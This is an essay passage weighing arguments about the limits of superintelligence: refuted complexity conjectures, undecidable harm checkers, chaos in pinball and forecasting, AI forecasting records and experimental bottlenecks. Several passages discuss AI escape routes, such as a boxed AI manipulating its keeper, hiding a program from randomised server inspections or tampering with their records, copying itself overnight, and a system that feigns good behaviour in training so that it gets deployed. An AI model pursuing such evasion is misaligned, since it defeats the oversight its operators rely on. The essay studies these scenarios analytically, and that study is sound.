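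Many complexity limits are conjectures. The best known is that P is not equal to NP, which means roughly that computers can quickly check the answers to some problems but can't quickly find them. Nearly all experts believe it, but nobody has proved it. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) notes that nobody has even proved, for any problem in NP, that the size of the general circuits (networks of simple logical operations) needed to solve it must grow faster than in proportion to the size of the input.

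The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. It states that the time needed to solve the three-switch puzzle must grow like 2^(δn) for some fixed δ above zero, as if a computer always had to try every setting of some fixed fraction of the switches. Hundreds of papers rely on it. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved it.

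Genewein and colleagues were reasonable to call these results "candidate refutations". Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reported that the proof checker Lean had verified a slightly weaker version of OpenAI's result, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, were helping to organize an independent review. At the end of October, NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* still described the proofs as awaiting independent verification. A few weeks later, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, treated the hypothesis as false and began repairing the results that relied on it. The refutation therefore looks likely to stand, though a paper that builds on a proof doesn't substitute for a completed review.

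The new methods run in time 2^(c·n·log log n/√log n), where c is a constant. The exponent still grows with n, but a little more slowly than n, so no fixed fraction of the switches needs an exhaustive search. This refutes the hypothesis but does not come close to proving that P equals NP.

The result also seems to have no practical use so far. In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) assumed that OpenAI's proof is correct and calculated how large a puzzle must be before the guaranteed time beats trying every setting. If c were 3, the puzzle would need more than about 10^126 switches, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. For puzzles with a few rules per switch, they used a sharper bound from part of the proof and found that the guarantee becomes useful only when the combined number of switches and rules is more than a billion binary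 digits long. The method might run faster than its proof guarantees, and someone may improve it, but the proof doesn't guarantee a gain on any such puzzle that anyone could write down. NDTV noted that the result also doesn't directly break existing encryption.

Most of the limits derived from the hypothesis still hold in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues replace it with an older conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which rules out only larger improvements, such as a running time of 2^(n^0.99). An algorithm that fast would still need about 2^933 steps for a thousand switches.

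Another conjecture was disproved in the same month. Experts had believed that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes close to n² steps, but according to Chukhin, two researchers found a method that takes about n^1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, ignoring constants, this saves about 1% of the work.

These cases give some support to both sides. Williams had publicly doubted the Exponential Time Hypothesis for years, and he told the news agency AFP that he felt vindicated (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026), but many of his colleagues had built on the hypothesis. Anyone who says that a superintelligence could never solve some problem quickly should say whether that is a theorem or a conjecture, since a conjecture can be false and an AI might refute it. However, the collapse of a famous limit didn't give anyone a practical route to anything.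 Anyone who expects a superintelligence to break a conjectured limit has to expect the break to have practical use, and the events of October 2026 are weak evidence for that.

### Can a program tell whether another program is harmful?

The limits so far mostly restrict an agent trying to get round a barrier. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies one to the people who build the barrier. It argues that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm humans.

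The proof relies on the halting problem, which has no solution. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will stop. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the result. If the checker outputs "stops", the program loops forever, and if the checker outputs "loops forever", the program stops. The checker is wrong in both cases, so no checker can be right about every program.

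Alfonseca and colleagues take any program that is harmless by itself and attach a harmful routine to the end. The combined program does harm if and only if the original program stops and the routine runs. A perfect detector of harm would therefore also be a perfect detector of stopping, which is impossible, so a perfect detector of harm cannot exist.

The proof is correct, but the title of their paper claims much more than the proof shows. They define a machine as *containable* if some control strategy blocks it whenever it would do harm and lets it run otherwise. A cautious keeper who blocks every program he can't prove safe would never let a harmful one run. His strategy fails to meet their definition only because it also blocks some harmless programs, which makes the machine less useful, perhaps much less, but no less safe.

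The theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but people can often settle the question for one program or a limited class. You can find out whether a program stops within a billion steps, for example, by running it for that long. Alfonseca and colleagues use the "busy beaver" problem to illustrate how hard the general question is. It asks which program of a given small size writes the most symbols before stopping. In 2016, about 40 programs with five internal states were still unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration settled them all and gave a machine-checked proof that the old record of 4,098 symbols was the maximum, though the general problem remains undecidable.

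Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can prove things about highly restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling. They think this can't help with superintelligence, because a machine useful against epidemics or poverty would need a general-purpose programming language and would take the state of the world as its input. That is a reasonable objection to proving things about the machine itself, but a weaker one to proving things about the barrier around it. A device that passes only one yes-or-no answer a day can be simple enough to verify completely, whatever program runs behind it. The proof won't show what people will do with the answers, or whether they will accept getting so little use from such an expensive machine.

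The theorem doesn't depend on intelligence, either. It applies equally to the software on a phone, and Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that we run billions of programs without any formal guarantee. They add that it isn't obvious whether this "practical safety" would carry over to a superintelligence. It may well not, since a phone app doesn't search for gaps in its own restrictions. But that worry is about what a superintelligence might try to do, which the theorem doesn't address.

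The same theorem applies to a superintelligence that writes a successor. The superintelligence has no general procedure for deciding whether any given successor would serve its goals, so it too would have to restrict itself to designs it can analyse or accept some risk. People can encrypt their files with a 256-bit key to keep a superintelligence out, and a superintelligence with access to a computer can do the same to keep people out of its own files.

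## Checking whether the route needs predictions nobody can make

A route can obey every law of physics and still depend on predictions that nobody can make. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes a familiar kind of story. An AI in a box makes a remark that leads its keeper to use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets, which sets off a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow. For the remark to be part of a plan and not a lucky accident, the AI must have foreseen how each person in the chain would react, and chaos theory gives some reason to think that nobody could do this.

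### Twelve bounces of a pinball

A system is *chaotic* if small differences in how it starts grow exponentially, so that two nearly identical starts soon lead to very different results. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) uses the example of three round disks at the top of a pinball table, each with a radius R of 2 cm and at least a distance L of 5 cm from its neighbours. The table is flat and frictionless and the ball loses no energy when it bounces, so the ball moves at a constant speed and is easier to predict than in a real machine.

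Suppose we are unsure of the ball's path by a tiny sideways distance d. Because the disk is curved, the two outermost possible paths meet its surface at angles that differ by at least d/R. Bouncing doubles this difference, because the ball leaves the surface at the same angle it arrived. When the ball reaches the next disk, 5 cm away, the two paths are at least 2L/R × d apart. With Heninger's numbers, 2L/R is 5, so the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

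An atom is about 10^-10 m wide. Twelve bounces multiply an uncertainty of that size by 5^12, or about 244 million, so it grows to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk in the middle or miss it.

| Uncertainty at the start | Bounces until it exceeds the disk's radius |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 4 |
| 0.1 thousandths of a millimetre | 8 |
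| 10^-10 m (the width of an atom) | 12 |

Each row is a thousand times more precise than the one above but extends the prediction by only four bounces. Thinking harder doesn't extend it at all, because the rules of the ball's motion are already simple and fully known.

Heninger overstates how much Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits prediction. He argues that no intelligence could predict the ball's path past 12 bounces, because the principle prevents anyone from locating the ball more precisely than an atom's width. But the principle restricts heavy objects very little, and physicists already track the 40 kg mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors to far less than that width. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, the principle alone would allow about 22 bounces, though heat also jostles the atoms in the ball and disks and probably lowers that number. The correction hardly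 weakens his argument, because knowing the starting position ten million times more precisely than an atom's width adds only about ten bounces.

### From prediction to skill

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue from cases like this that some tasks have a low ceiling. Easy tasks like noughts and crosses leave little room for improvement, but so do tasks so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly. If someone can prove that a system is chaotic, they argue, extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, because reliable predictions soon become impossible and so nobody can base plans on them. Weather simulations are useful for several days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local climate.

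A chaotic system can still have predictable averages. Nobody can know whether it will rain in London on a given day next year, but anyone can look up how often it rains there in that month. A superintelligence might be much better than we are at finding such patterns. This is harder in some chaotic systems, because their averages also drift unpredictably or because they can settle into quite different patterns depending on how they start.

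Heninger and Johnson also apply the idea to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, although it is unclear how much this affects the behaviour of a whole brain. They think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably inherently unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over someone. That is plausible, but many goals don't require precise control. For example, a fraudster who writes to a million people doesn't need to know which of them will pay.

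### Steering instead of predicting

Some pinball players are far better than others, although none of them can predict the thirteenth bounce. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, so it rarely enters the chaotic part of the table. He sees this as evidence of a ceiling, since even the best players have to avoid part of the board. His critics count it as evidence against a ceiling, because the player's goal is a high score, and we can't infer the limit on the score from the limit on predicting the ball.

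Under the fivefold rule, a player can control the ball without being able to predict its path far ahead. Suppose he can locate the ball to within 0.1 mm after each bounce and nudge it back on course equally precisely. The error grows to about half a millimetre before the next correction, so he can keep the ball between the disks indefinitely. If he corrects it only at every third bounce, the error reaches about 1.25 cm, and at every fourth it passes 6 cm and he loses the ball. He has to look and act often enough, but he doesn't need atomic precision or great intelligence. Engineers use fast automatic controls in much the same way to hold the unstable plasma inside experimental fusion reactors.

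An agent that only needs a high score could also get one without playing the game in the usual way. It could guide the ball with a magnet, reprogram the machine, or pay a champion to play. Heninger's calculation doesn't cover these methods, because his model contains only a ball and three disks.

Critics add that if living among chaotic systems prevented long-range success, it would have prevented ours. People can't predict the weather a month ahead, yet they grow crops and build roofs. To establish that chaos puts a general limit on superintelligence, someone would have to show that humans have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world and that the rest is noise. Nobody has shown this, and if it were true, human science would be nearly finished too. I think this defeats the argument for a general limit, but particular limits remain because some routes do depend on predictions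 that chaos makes impossible.

### When the agent can't avoid the chaos

Steering events requires repeated observation and action. The AI in the tone-of-voice story can't observe or act once the keeper walks away, so its plan has to work without any corrections. If the keeper returned every day and talked about his life, the AI could adjust its remarks as it went. A claim about a boxed AI should therefore specify how often the AI can send messages and what it learns about their effects.

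Avoiding a prediction also requires an alternative. A pinball player can use the ramps because the designer put them there, but an opponent can choose a situation where prediction fails. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move by rolling a die will, on average, win, draw and lose equally often against any opponent, because there is no pattern for a cleverer opponent to find.

The die helps only while the choice stays hidden. The Ishikawa laboratory in Tokyo built a robot hand that wins at rock-paper-scissors by watching the human hand with a high-speed camera and forming the winning shape a few milliseconds later. In effect the robot moves second, so it doesn't have to predict anything.

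People guarding an AI can also use randomness to remove the advantage of better prediction. Suppose an AI needs to keep a hidden program on one of ten servers for 30 days, and every day its operators roll a ten-sided die to choose one server for a thorough inspection. The chance that they never pick the server with the program is 0.9^30, or about 4%. Moving the program around doesn't help, since the AI can't foresee the rolls. A superintelligence has the same 4% chance as a mediocre hacker unless it can defeat the inspections, interfere with the rolls, or shorten the plan. It might disguise the program so well that the inspectors miss it, or tamper with the record of the rolls. It might also find a plan that takes only three days, which would raise its chance of escaping inspection to 73%.

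### Planning years ahead

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman apply a similar argument to strategy. They accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build an AI that has long-term goals and far outperforms today's humans in many fields. They doubt that it would have a decisive advantage, because the people it faced would have powerful AI tools of their own.

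Those tools would have only *short-term* goals, where the result is something people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or software. A *long-term* goal, such as making a company as valuable as possible over ten years, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has tried it. Barak and Edelman's central claim is that superior information processing helps much less with long-term goals.

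Barak and Edelman argue that forecasts get worse the further ahead people try to predict, until even the best is no better than a simple rule of thumb. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip both "clocklike" questions, which a rule of thumb can answer, and "cloud-like" ones, which nobody can answer well, and to work on those in between, where effort helps. Barak and Edelman imagine one firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and another staffed entirely by AI. They expect the AI engineers to be enormously useful and the AI chief executive to add little, because an elaborate plan with a prepared answer to every possible move soon fails in an unpredictable world.

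Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on their army entrance examinations. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. They argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, roughly three standard deviations above average. But the same figures partly support the opposite view, because higher scores went with larger companies. Heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 above average, and those with 25 to 249 scored 0.6. Like Grace's figures on income, the comparison also covers only differences among humans, which reveal little about a much larger lead in intelligence.

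One reply is that chaos erases information about the starting point only in systems that keep returning to the same range of states, as the weather does. Wealth and technology have kept growing instead. If one investor earns 5% a year and another earns 7%, after 30 years the first has 4.3 times the original sum and the second has 7.6 times. Neither has to foresee the events of any particular year. Some slow processes are also easier to predict than fast ones. Astronomers can time an eclipse in 2100, though nobody knows whether clouds will hide it.

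A defender of Barak and Edelman can answer that a simple rule captures such long-run trends as well as a complicated one, so the cleverer planner still gains no edge. That is a good answer about forecasting the trend, but the investor who earns 7% wins by doing slightly better every year, not by forecasting. Barak and Edelman grant that AI will be excellent at short-term work, and an AI could turn many short-term gains into a large long-term lead with no strategy beyond gathering resources. But they also argue that people would have excellent AI engineers too and would start with far more resources, which could stop it.

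This depends on people being able to build such tools and trust them. Critics say it is hard to define a task like "defend this network" precisely enough for a tool with only short-term goals. They also warn that training on short tasks might produce a system with long-term goals that would perform well in training so that people would deploy it unchanged. Barak and Edelman think a long-term goal would emerge consistently only if it were linked to what the training rewards. For example, a system rewarded separately for each piece of software has no reason to spoil one piece to make later ones easier. Both sides are speculating about what training would produce. If the critics are right even some of the time, people can't count on all their tools in the contest.

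If long-range planning offers no advantage, an AI can choose a short plan, such as breaking into a large number of computers within a day. The argument from noise is therefore a reason to doubt schemes that take decades, but little reason to doubt fast ones. A reader commenting on Barak and Edelman's essay adds that they would have to show that every long-range plan fails, because an AI needs only one that works. But the AI would also have to recognize that plan in advance, which noise makes difficult.

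### How well AI systems forecast

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that intelligence easily leads to power, claimed in 2025 that AI will not be much better than trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. Unlike most claims in this debate, theirs can be checked against a record of results.

In 2025, bots forecast less accurately than the best human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that one bot came 37th of 551 in that summer's Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting website Metaculus. Bots also trailed *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of accuracy, on a test called ForecastBench. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had 0.101. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, which counts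 as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Always answering 50% gives 0.25.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and humans came third and fourth. The race was fairly close. About two weeks before the end, a bot led the best human by 661 points to 621, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). A year earlier de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He has changed his mind, though he now also works with an AI forecasting company.

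Winning one contest against hundreds of entrants takes some luck, so comparisons between teams are better evidence. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
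| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap is so small that, if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce one at least as large about 94% of the time. Among individuals, human professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten a season earlier.

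Results from ForecastBench support the same conclusion. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer distinguish several systems from superforecasters in accuracy. On questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate the comparison from there.

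Another problem is that forecasters can see the market's price when they answer the market questions. *The copier line*, a sceptical analysis of the results, compares 527 ForecastBench entries with that price and finds that 437 did significantly worse. Only two seemed to do better, about as many as chance would produce. Copying the price would have beaten most entries, so matching superforecasters on these questions may take less foresight than it appears to.

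Some companies do report profits from betting against the market. According to Hindustan Times, FutureSearch made 6% in about three months on a $100,000 portfolio, and a developer at another company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. But the second result was the sixth-best return in the history of the betting platform Kalshi, and the biggest winners among many gamblers will include some who were mostly lucky.

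So far, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim holds, because AI has matched trained humans without greatly outdoing them. But it looks less secure than it did in 2025. The bot team closed a gap of 20 points in about a year, and nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop at the human level. If the gap stays near zero for several years while the underlying models keep improving, that would be evidence that forecasts can't get much better than those of trained humans.

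### Beating forecasters and seeing far ahead

Even a clear victory over human forecasters wouldn't show how far ahead an AI can forecast. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that a high success rate means little if the questions are easy, so we can only rank forecasters against one another. The questions in the summer Cup also had to have answers by September, so the winner showed that it could forecast events a few months away better than its rivals. The result doesn't show whether it could forecast anything useful about the next decade.

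Skill does extend the horizon to some degree. In a 2015 study described by Hindustan Times, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters were clearly far from the limit. But we can't infer from this how far ahead a superintelligence would see, because two data points fit more than one pattern. If each comparable gain in skill adds 240 days, as extra precision adds a fixed number of bounces in pinball, the next gain would extend the horizon to 540 days. If each gain multiplies the horizon by five, the next would extend it to 1,500 days, or about four years.

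AI forecasters can also practise in a way that people can't. Their owners can give them only the information available before some past event, ask for a forecast, and repeat this with different instructions. A person has to wait ten years to check a ten-year forecast, but an AI could in principle test thousands of them in an afternoon. This works only if the AI didn't learn the outcome from its training data. There are also far fewer independent decades than independent weeks in history to test on, so practice will probably improve short forecasts more than long ones.

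Many routes need only short-term forecasts. An AI that wants to copy itself to another computer tonight needs to predict whether anyone will check the logs before morning, not who will win an election in eight years.

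## Checking whether the route needs knowledge that only experiment can give

Some routes depend on facts nobody has measured yet, such as how a new drug behaves in a living body. The more a superintelligence could work out by reasoning about the data it already has, the less this would obstruct it. If it could work out nearly everything, keeping it away from laboratories would achieve very little.

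### The stars and the apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes the boldest claim for the power of thought. Its characters live in a world where the average IQ is 140 by our standards and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day the stars begin to brighten or dim, one star each second, which gives people one bit of information a second. After about a month and a half they have 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid like a picture. A second picture comes ten years later, and a third ten years after that. By then physicists have worked out that the pictures show objects moving in five-dimensional space, and they have roughly the right equations for the motion.

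Yudkowsky concludes that humans, even Einstein, learn only a tiny part of what their observations could teach them. He argues that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "as a hypothesis" by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading one. At least three frames are needed to show that the apple is speeding up, because two show only that it has moved.

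He accepts that one bit can at most halve the possibilities, that repetition adds no information, and that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. But he thinks people wrongly assume that such limits must lie near the scale they are used to. His example is a supernova, whose power is limited but still far too great for a fireproof suit to withstand.

The story's ending is less radical than its moral. The characters turn out to live in a simulation run by slow-witted aliens. They escape by reading the aliens' physics papers, sending orders to the aliens' laboratories, and paying a dupe to mix the vials that arrive by post. Their escape therefore relies on experiments and equipment that others had already provided.

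### What three frames can show

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, examined the claim about the apple in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). titotal grants that the first frames are enormously informative. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near its centre shift more than marks near its edge, and some marks vanish on one side while new ones appear on the other. An AI could guess from this that the red patch is a solid object in three dimensions. The next few frames would suggest that it falls with constant acceleration. After that the returns shrink quickly, because frame 21 of a fall adds almost nothing to the first 20.

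The trouble is that many theories predict a steadily accelerating apple:

| Theory | What it assumes outside the picture |
|---|---|
| Objects speed up unless something stops them | Nothing |
| The ground exerts a constant force on everything | Nothing |
| A hidden property, like electric charge, draws objects to the ground | The property |
| The camera is in a spaceship that accelerates steadily | The spaceship |
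| Newton's gravity | A mass about 10^25 times the apple's, with its centre millions of times farther away than anything in view |
| General relativity | The same mass, which also curves space and time |

An AI that prefers simple explanations would have little reason to choose either of the last two. Two apples falling side by side would even look like evidence against Newton, because they accelerate towards the ground and not towards each other. Newton's theory does predict that they attract each other, but far too weakly for a webcam. For two apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart, the force is

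F = Gm²/r² = (6.67 × 10^-11 × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10^-12 newtons.

Dividing by the mass gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10^-11 metres per second squared, so in ten seconds each apple would move about 13 times the width of an atom. (titotal's figure is roughly ten times smaller, apparently through a slip in dividing by the mass, but the conclusion is the same.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in the 1790s, but he needed an experiment designed for the purpose, with lead weights of about 160 kg, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

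Relativity is even harder to detect. Astronomers found the evidence for it in Mercury's orbit, which drifts by about a hundredth of a degree a century, and in starlight, which bends by less than a thousandth of a degree as it passes the Sun. For a falling apple, Newton's and Einstein's predictions differ by roughly one part in a billion. Three frames from an ordinary webcam cover about a fifteenth of a second, in which a dropped apple falls 2.2 cm. Over that distance, the two predictions differ by less than the width of an atom.

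More frames wouldn't help, because practically none of the millions of bits in them depends on which theory is true. Suppose the AI starts out thinking that Newton's theory is 100 times as likely as Einstein's. An observation that both theories predict equally well leaves the odds at 100 to 1, and so do a million more like it. This follows from Yudkowsky's own rule about correlation.

titotal also played a trick on the reader. The pictures of an apple and of grass in the post are computer graphics, and the software behind them used neither theory of gravity. An AI that inferred relativity from them would have been wrong about where the pictures came from and right about our universe only by luck.

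### Having a hypothesis and knowing it is true

Yudkowsky claimed only that relativity would be "under direct consideration", which titotal took to mean that the AI would think it fairly likely. On a weaker reading, a mind that has explored all of geometry already has Einstein's equations on its list of possible theories. That is plausible, since the mathematician Bernhard Riemann invented the geometry decades before Einstein needed it. But on this reading the apple contributes hardly anything, and an agent can't rely on a theory just because it is on a long list.

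An untested hypothesis can still be valuable, because it suggests what to measure. Relativity predicts that clocks on navigation satellites will run slightly fast, but some of the engineers who built the first of these satellites doubted it. So in 1977 they fitted a test satellite with a correction they could switch on later, ran its clock uncorrected for about 20 days, and found the predicted drift. The right hypothesis reduced the work to one short experiment, but they still had to put a clock in orbit.

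One commenter on the post questions whether Newton's theory should be favored as the simpler one. Relativity might be just as simple to a mind as fluent in curved geometry as we are in flat geometry. It is harder to calculate with, but that doesn't make it less simple, and physicists often admire equations they can barely solve. titotal replied that relativity does look natural to someone who knows what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, which three frames of an apple don't reveal. The commenter didn't defend the three-frame claim.

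Another commenter suggests thinking of the machine as an approximation of AIXI, an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable explanation and favours the shortest. The commenter guesses that the laws of physics would fit into less than a kilobyte, so a few megabytes of images might be plenty to infer them from. A third points out that an explanation of a picture also has to cover the camera, the planet and the existence of apples, which takes far more space than the laws do. An agent that favours the shortest total explanation might therefore settle on false laws that make the rest easier to describe.

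titotal's case against the three-frame claim is convincing, but it has little bearing on a real AI system, as titotal admits. Such a system would start with centuries of recorded experiments. The useful question is how much more it could learn from those records, and which facts it would still have to go out and measure.

### Experiments that take time

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, thinks a superintelligence would have to measure a great deal. In 2008 he coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back, and he restated his objection in 2017 in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argues that nobody can work out how the body ages just by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it. Someone has to do experiments, and many of them give contradictory results that lead to more experiments. The work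 takes days, months or years because a cell's metabolism can't be hurried. He also argues that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

Kelly thinks simulation doesn't remove the problem. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one only if it leaves something out, and researchers have to test real cells, at their normal speed, to check that the omission doesn't matter. He agrees that AI will speed up science considerably but denies that the discoveries will be instant.

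A reply on a personal blog, *Think Twice* (2013), lists four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, use less material, run many in parallel, and choose better ones. It describes a machine that tests 1,536 compounds at once, and suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn.

An invented example shows that that ratio is possible. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds has some effect on cells, the compounds don't interfere with one another, and a test takes 30 days. An experimenter can mix half of the compounds together, test the mixture, discard the half that doesn't contain the right one, and repeat with the rest. Ten tests are enough, because 2^10 is 1,024.

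| Method | Most tests needed | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| One compound after another | 1,000 | 82 years |
| Halving the candidates each time | 10 | 300 days |
| All compounds at once | 1,000 | 30 days |

Good choices and parallel equipment save a great deal of time. But everything in the table takes at least 30 days, and a project in which each experiment depends on the previous result needs several such periods. An agent could shorten this only by finding a faster test or by already knowing enough to skip it. Kelly is right that there is a minimum, but he gives no reason to think that science today is close to it.

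*Think Twice* also argues that people overlook what they already have. The Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, yet nobody is known to have flown one until 1783. Lenses existed for more than two thousand years before anyone built a microscope and saw a cell. These are decent examples of people lacking ideas rather than data. The essay's other example is weaker. In one study, half the participants recognized Napoleon in a portrait of only 6 by 7 pixels, which the essay puts at 168 bits. They could because they already knew his face. Choosing one face from a million familiar ones takes only about 20 bits, but nobody, however clever, could draw an unfamiliar face accurately from those 42 pixels.

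### The shapes of proteins

Predicting protein structure is the best real test of the two views so far. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and its function depends heavily on that shape. Biologists usually had to determine shapes in the laboratory, with X-rays for example, and a single protein could take months or years. In 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 entered a contest to predict protein shapes that the organizers had kept secret, and it predicted many of them about as accurately as laboratories measure them.

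DeepMind trained AlphaFold on roughly 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories had been filling since 1971. The program also compares a protein's sequence with those of its relatives in other species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand for each measured structure in the training data.

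AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from half a century of laboratory measurements, which contained far more information than anyone had managed to extract. Someone in 2010 who judged a route slow because it required thousands of unknown protein shapes would therefore have been wrong, even though the laboratory methods were slow. But AlphaFold couldn't have learned to predict shapes without those measurements, and it does less well on proteins with few known relatives. A predicted shape also doesn't show whether a drug that fits it will be safe to swallow. Anyone who expects the next biological problem to be solved the same way should be able to point to a comparable archive of measurements.

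### When intelligence is no longer what is missing

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, 2024). He then asks what limits progress when intelligence is plentiful. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists his five answers: experiments take real time, some problems need data that nobody has, some systems are intrinsically complex, people may resist or have to stay involved, and physical laws are absolute.

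Amodei expects these factors to limit intelligence heavily at first. He thinks that over time intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors", though they never disappear entirely. Suppose a project takes ten years, with four spent thinking and six spent waiting for experiments. Instant thinking would shorten it to six years. If better thinking also halved the number of experiments, it would take three. If researchers then found a way to get the same information from cells in a dish instead of live animals, in a tenth of the time, it would take less than four months. But before relying on the new method, they would have to compare it with the old one at least once, at the old speed.

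Some readers of the essay think it sets the limits too low. One doubts that anyone can be confident a bottleneck is unavoidable when AI systems could put many times more thought into the problem than our whole civilization has. Another expects humanlike robots to make laboratory work at least ten times faster than it is with human hands. The second objection is more useful because it is specific about what would change. Robots would remove the delays caused by people's working hours and slow hands, but not the time spent waiting for cells to grow.

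### Proofs and enzymes

Experiments matter least in mathematics, since a proof needs no measurements. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the company claims a full or partial result on roughly 9% of them. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

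People have confirmed only part of this. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, so a computer had checked every step. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found only one with a Lean proof. The verified share was still about 42% at the end of November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in the same article, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors that may be serious.

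Lean can confirm that a proof is valid without confirming that it proves what people think it does. OpenAI announced in September that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem anyway.

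There is a similar dispute over OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles, is mathematically well founded. Five outside physicists accepted the result on 10 November after checking that the Lean version matched the problem. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official statement of the prize problem explicitly excludes this weak kind of existence proof.

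These results are good evidence that, in some fields, the obstacle was a shortage of thought. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, quoted in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. Human reviewers now delay the acceptance of such proofs, but an AI could use a theorem for its own purposes without waiting for them.

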